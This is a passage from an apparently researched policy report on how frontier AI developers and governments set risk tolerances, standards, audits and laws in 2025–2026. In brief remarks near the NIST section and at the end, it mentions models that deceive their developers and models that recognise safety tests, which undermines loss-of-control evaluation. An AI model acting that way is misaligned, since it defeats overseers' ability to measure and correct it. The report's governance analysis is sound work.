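Advocates of numerical limits often point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites British nuclear regulators, who treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

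A frontier developer could not support such a figure from experience. By a statistical rule of thumb, *n* years without an accident show with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. A developer would therefore need about 30,000 accident-free years to show that a model's risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year. Companies usually replace their models within a year or two, and the next model may have different abilities.

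Campos replied that the nuclear industry once had the same difficulty. In the 1970s there were too few serious accidents to reveal the true rate, so people could believe it was one per decade or one per millennium. Engineers responded with probabilistic risk assessment. They split a possible disaster into steps, such as a broken pipe followed by a failed pump and a failed backup, then estimated the probability of each step and combined the estimates. Campos argued that an industry becomes more careful by doing this repeatedly, even when its first estimates are poor.

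The history shows that risks can be estimated without a record of accidents, but it offers less reassurance that the estimates would be good. Engineers could test pumps and knew the physics of a reactor, and Campos himself wrote that people understand nuclear plants far better than large AI models. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, adds that nuclear technology changes slowly and that many other industries face accidents rather than deliberate attacks. It recommends finance as a model for managing fast-changing risks and cybersecurity as a model for dealing with attacks.

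Chernobyl also complicates this argument. Campos cited it to show that companies need to search for risks more widely, but it shows too that a calculated probability includes only the accidents somebody thought to model. For AI, the missing scenarios could easily matter more than the ones included.

A risk estimate for a frontier model today therefore can't honestly be as precise as one in aviation, and it is more reasonable to ask developers for rough ranges. If a developer estimates a risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year and publishes its reasons, critics can dispute the estimate and the developer can revise it. Campos and colleagues give an illustrative tolerance of a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Because the tolerance is stated as a number, readers can easily see that it is extremely loose by aviation's standards.

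The remaining disagreement is about what a developer should do when it cannot show that its risk is acceptable. Campos holds that such a developer has failed and should not proceed. On a strict reading, this would stop most frontier development until the science improves. Anthropic accepts that developers should have to make a strong argument for safety, but it will not commit to that requirement unconditionally while other developers carry on.

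### Gaps in science, misfits and failures to implement

Immature science explains only some of these shortcomings. *Open Problems* distinguishes three kinds of problem: those where experts lack a scientific or technical consensus, those where frontier AI fits badly with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it properly.

The paper lists ten open problems in the planning stage, when an organisation sets its scope, objectives and risk criteria. Ziosi and colleagues class five as misfits and five as failures of implementation, and attribute none mainly to a lack of scientific consensus.

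Defining acceptable risk in terms of actual harm is one area where standard risk management fits frontier AI poorly. Capability thresholds leave out the threat from attackers, as the Berkeley researchers' 25-point threshold for weapons did, and they work poorly for harms that capability tests would not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. Standard methods for weighing options, such as cost-benefit analysis, are also hard to apply when uncertainty is high and many harms have no price. Better science would help with both problems, but standards bodies would also have to change their methods.

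Campos's 2025 framework depends on a link between benchmark scores and the probability of harm. The lack of an established link looks more like a scientific gap than one a company could close by adopting a better policy. If a regulator required companies to report that probability now, they would have to guess.

Developers compare new models with different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulators also use a relative test, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But Raman and colleagues warned that such comparisons can let the total risk grow with every release. If each AI model were 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6, although each comparison would show only a small increase.

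Ziosi and colleagues class this as a failure of implementation. Safety engineers already work with residual risk, which is an absolute quantity, so developers could agree on a fixed baseline and report against it without waiting for a new standard. Anthropic has partly addressed the problem by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

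## Standards in law and company practice, 2025 and 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, a month before Ziosi and colleagues published their list of open problems. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than fifty people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

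### What the American laws require

The clause on standards requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it names no particular standard.

SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use standards. On a literal reading, a developer could comply by explaining that it has adopted some of ISO's terminology and little else. Some summaries make the requirement sound stricter. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* says that frameworks must "show alignment" with standards, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also refers to a developer's alignment with them.

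California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. If Firm A, from the earlier example, wrote that it would keep its residual risk below 1 in 1,000 a year, it would have a legal duty to do so. If it wrote only that ISO 31000 had informed its thinking, it would have almost no duty. The law therefore makes a precise commitment legally riskier for a company than a vague one. A developer can amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

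Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wanted a federal law to go further than SB 53. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it proposed letting agencies start a formal standard-setting process and require companies to meet the resulting standards. The standards could draw on best practices companies had already developed.

There is a case for California's looser approach. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that rules written too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose it, and government bodies check their claims. Marta Ziosi and Nada Madkour, who worked on the Oxford and Berkeley papers,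 helped write the report.

Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in a framework as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The value of the clause on standards also depends on that choice. Outsiders would learn almost nothing if the state accepted a sentence about ISO 31000, but they could compare one developer's limits with another's if it expected each developer to explain which steps it follows and what risk criteria it has set.

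New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's text, and it takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

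### The European code

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is closer to the ISO process. Signatories commit to identify and analyse systemic risks, decide in advance how to judge whether those risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are. They must define measurable risk tiers and allow a safety margin, much as the Berkeley Profile recommends, but they still propose the tiers themselves.

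The code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act gives formal standards more force than the American state laws do. Once Europe has a harmonised standard for these duties, regulators will presume that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers.

In November 2025 METR (2025) published a sample company framework with example wording and blanks for a developer to fill in. It drew mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. METR said it did not believe the sample was state of the art or that it "reduces risks to acceptable levels", so a company could adopt it and have a heading for every step of the risk management process but still take too much risk.

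OpenAI has written a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in Europe and California. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it makes one OpenAI subsidiary responsible for EU compliance and another for compliance with California's law, and requires a formal review at least every 12 months. ISO and NIST both ask for this sort of clear accountability, though it doesn't show how much risk OpenAI will accept.

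### Citation, mapping, certification and audit

A company can cite a standard by naming it as an influence. Mapping a policy to a standard takes more work, because the company has to show which part of its policy meets each part of the standard. Outsiders can then look for gaps. In certification, an accredited body checks the company against a standard's requirements. An audit may also use a published standard, or it may test only whether the company kept its own promises.

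A policy's name is weaker evidence than any of these. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists policies from twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI's is called a Risk Management Framework, almost the same title as NIST's. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, so in ISO's terms it could analyse a risk without ever treating it.

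In practice, companies mostly seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. Amazon's cloud business had announced its own in November 2024 for a list of named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. The conclusions a reader can draw from a certificate therefore depend on what it covers.

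Even a certificate covering a whole company would not show that its models' risk is acceptable, because the standard sets no limit on risk. Firms A and B could both pass without the certifier checking whether their estimate of 1 in 2,000 was sound.

Audits can have the same weakness. If an auditor checks only whether Firm A followed its own framework, Firm A passes. Under a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would check a developer's compliance and also assess whether its framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. Firm A could fail that second test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, would license the auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor's methods were obsolete.

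California's 2026 law SB 813 sets up a system of state-approved verification organisations, but no developer has to use one (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving these organisations. A second law, AB 1405, creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029 but doesn't require developers to hire them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

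It's not clear what these auditors will be able to measure. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework because its main requirements relied on evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and a supply of certified assessors that did not yet exist. It expected these to take several years to develop. An auditor hired this month can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but will find it much harder to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

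### How outside reviewers graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, each in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades and set no fixed weights for the indicators.

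Two of the index's six areas cover risk management directly. "Risk assessment" concerns work that companies have done, such as tests for dangerous abilities, uplift studies with human participants and outside testing before release. "Safety frameworks" concerns their published policies, which the experts graded on risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. These criteria are close to the steps in ISO 31000.

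| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | Not graded |

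OpenAI narrowly led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used more varied outside testers. Anthropic had the best framework, but the Future of Life Institute advised it to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, a change Campos had asked for in 2023. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a deployment without top executives' agreement. OpenAI's leaders could override the company's safety advisory group.

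An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not guarantee a high grade. Anthropic had held one for more than a year when the experts gave its risk assessment a C+.

The index is not a neutral test of whether the standards work. The indicators for safety frameworks came from SaferAI, the organisation Campos founded, so a company that manages risk in the way he recommends will tend to score well. The institute also lobbies for binding rules. It could not verify what companies told it, and it acknowledges that poor disclosure can look like poor practice. The changes since winter are hard to interpret because this edition added indicators on military use and safety incidents. Large gaps between companies, such as the gap between a developer with no published framework and one with a detailed framework, are more reliable than small ones.

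### Voluntary standards in court

A voluntary standard can matter in a US negligence case, where the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. A victim can cite a recognised standard that the company ignored, and the company can cite one that it followed. Some argue on this basis that documents such as the NIST framework already carry legal weight, even though no law requires developers to use them.

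But courts treat such standards as evidence and can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tug owners did not supply radios either.

A later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), gave a rule of thumb for reasonable care. A precaution is required if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Firm A accepts a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 and has a residual risk of 1 in 2,000 a year. If the attack would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected loss is $5 million a year. Another safeguard that cut the risk to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the expected loss to $1 million, saving $4 million a year. If that safeguard cost $1 million,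 a court could find Firm A negligent for leaving it out, even though the firm had stayed within its own limit.

Negligence law is stricter than the standards in that a judge or jury can reject the limit a company chose. But the victim has to show that the company's carelessness caused the harm, which may be hard if an attacker used several models. The court would also need probabilities that experts cannot estimate well. And a lawsuit comes after the damage, which in a catastrophe could be more than any company can pay.

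SB 813 treats outside verification the same way. Moses quotes its rule that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a developer's liability.

Some states have made following the NIST framework part of a legal defence. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself if it finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a similar defence to companies that discovered and fixed a violation while following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so companies can't rely on its defence.

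These defences give a company a reason to adopt a standard, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk. Colorado's original law addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the Texas law mainly prohibits certain harmful uses of AI. A similar defence for frontier developers would be harder to justify while the standards let each company choose its own risk tolerance.

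### NIST's work since 2024

NIST's draft guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models, AI 800-1, is closer to frontier developers' concerns than NIST's general framework. NIST released the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. The guidance is mainly for companies that first develop a foundation model. It asks them to anticipate misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft, and measure and deal with the risk before deployment. After release, they should watch for misuse and report on what they do.

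A developer following AI 800-1 would consider what a model might enable before the model exists. This partly corrects a weakness in the Generative AI Profile, which left out risks that lacked an empirical record. But the guidance is about misuse by people, so it largely leaves out models that deceive their developers. The second draft also took its definition of "dual-use foundation model" from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked within days of the draft's release.

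In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. This shows that a government can rewrite a national standard for its own political reasons, much as a company can rewrite its policy. The changes would not make the framework more specific about catastrophic risk.

NIST's guidance also continues to describe outcomes and leave the method open. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a profile applying its cybersecurity framework to AI. According to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the draft suggests priorities and refers readers to technical sources but gives no specific instructions for reaching the outcomes it recommends. Ee and colleagues had asked for more detailed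 controls two years earlier.

### Proposals for standards set by government

During 2026, the argument shifted from whether companies should adopt standards to who should write them. In September, ARI (2026), the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", and for compulsory independent audits.

California's government reached a similar position two months later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order a dangerous model to shut down and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations are not law. Moses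 notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that taking effect sooner can require a two-thirds vote. For now, no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. The government has already used similar power without such a law. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it under an export-control directive that cited national security. If officials are going to make decisions like this, companies and the public have good reason to want the criteria published in advance.

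*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have the government write such criteria. NIST would work with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, to check that the safeguards matched the hazard.

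The proposal borrows from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and from biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic had also borrowed from biosafety levels, but under this plan a company could not set the threshold for each level itself or relax its safeguards when a competitor took the lead. The plan would also give NIST a very different role from its role in 2023, when it let each organisation set its own risk tolerance.

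Government levels could still have the same fault that Campos found in company policies, since neither a hazard level nor a list of safeguards shows how much risk remains. The agencies would also need to set their own risk tolerance and find a way to estimate whether a model met it. The proposal gives them six months to publish the levels, which is very little time if the Institute for Security and Technology is right about how long the measurement work will take. The agencies could start with biological weapons, for which the Berkeley researchers have already suggested a threshold and a way to test for it. Loss of control would be much harder to test for, because a model may recognise the test.
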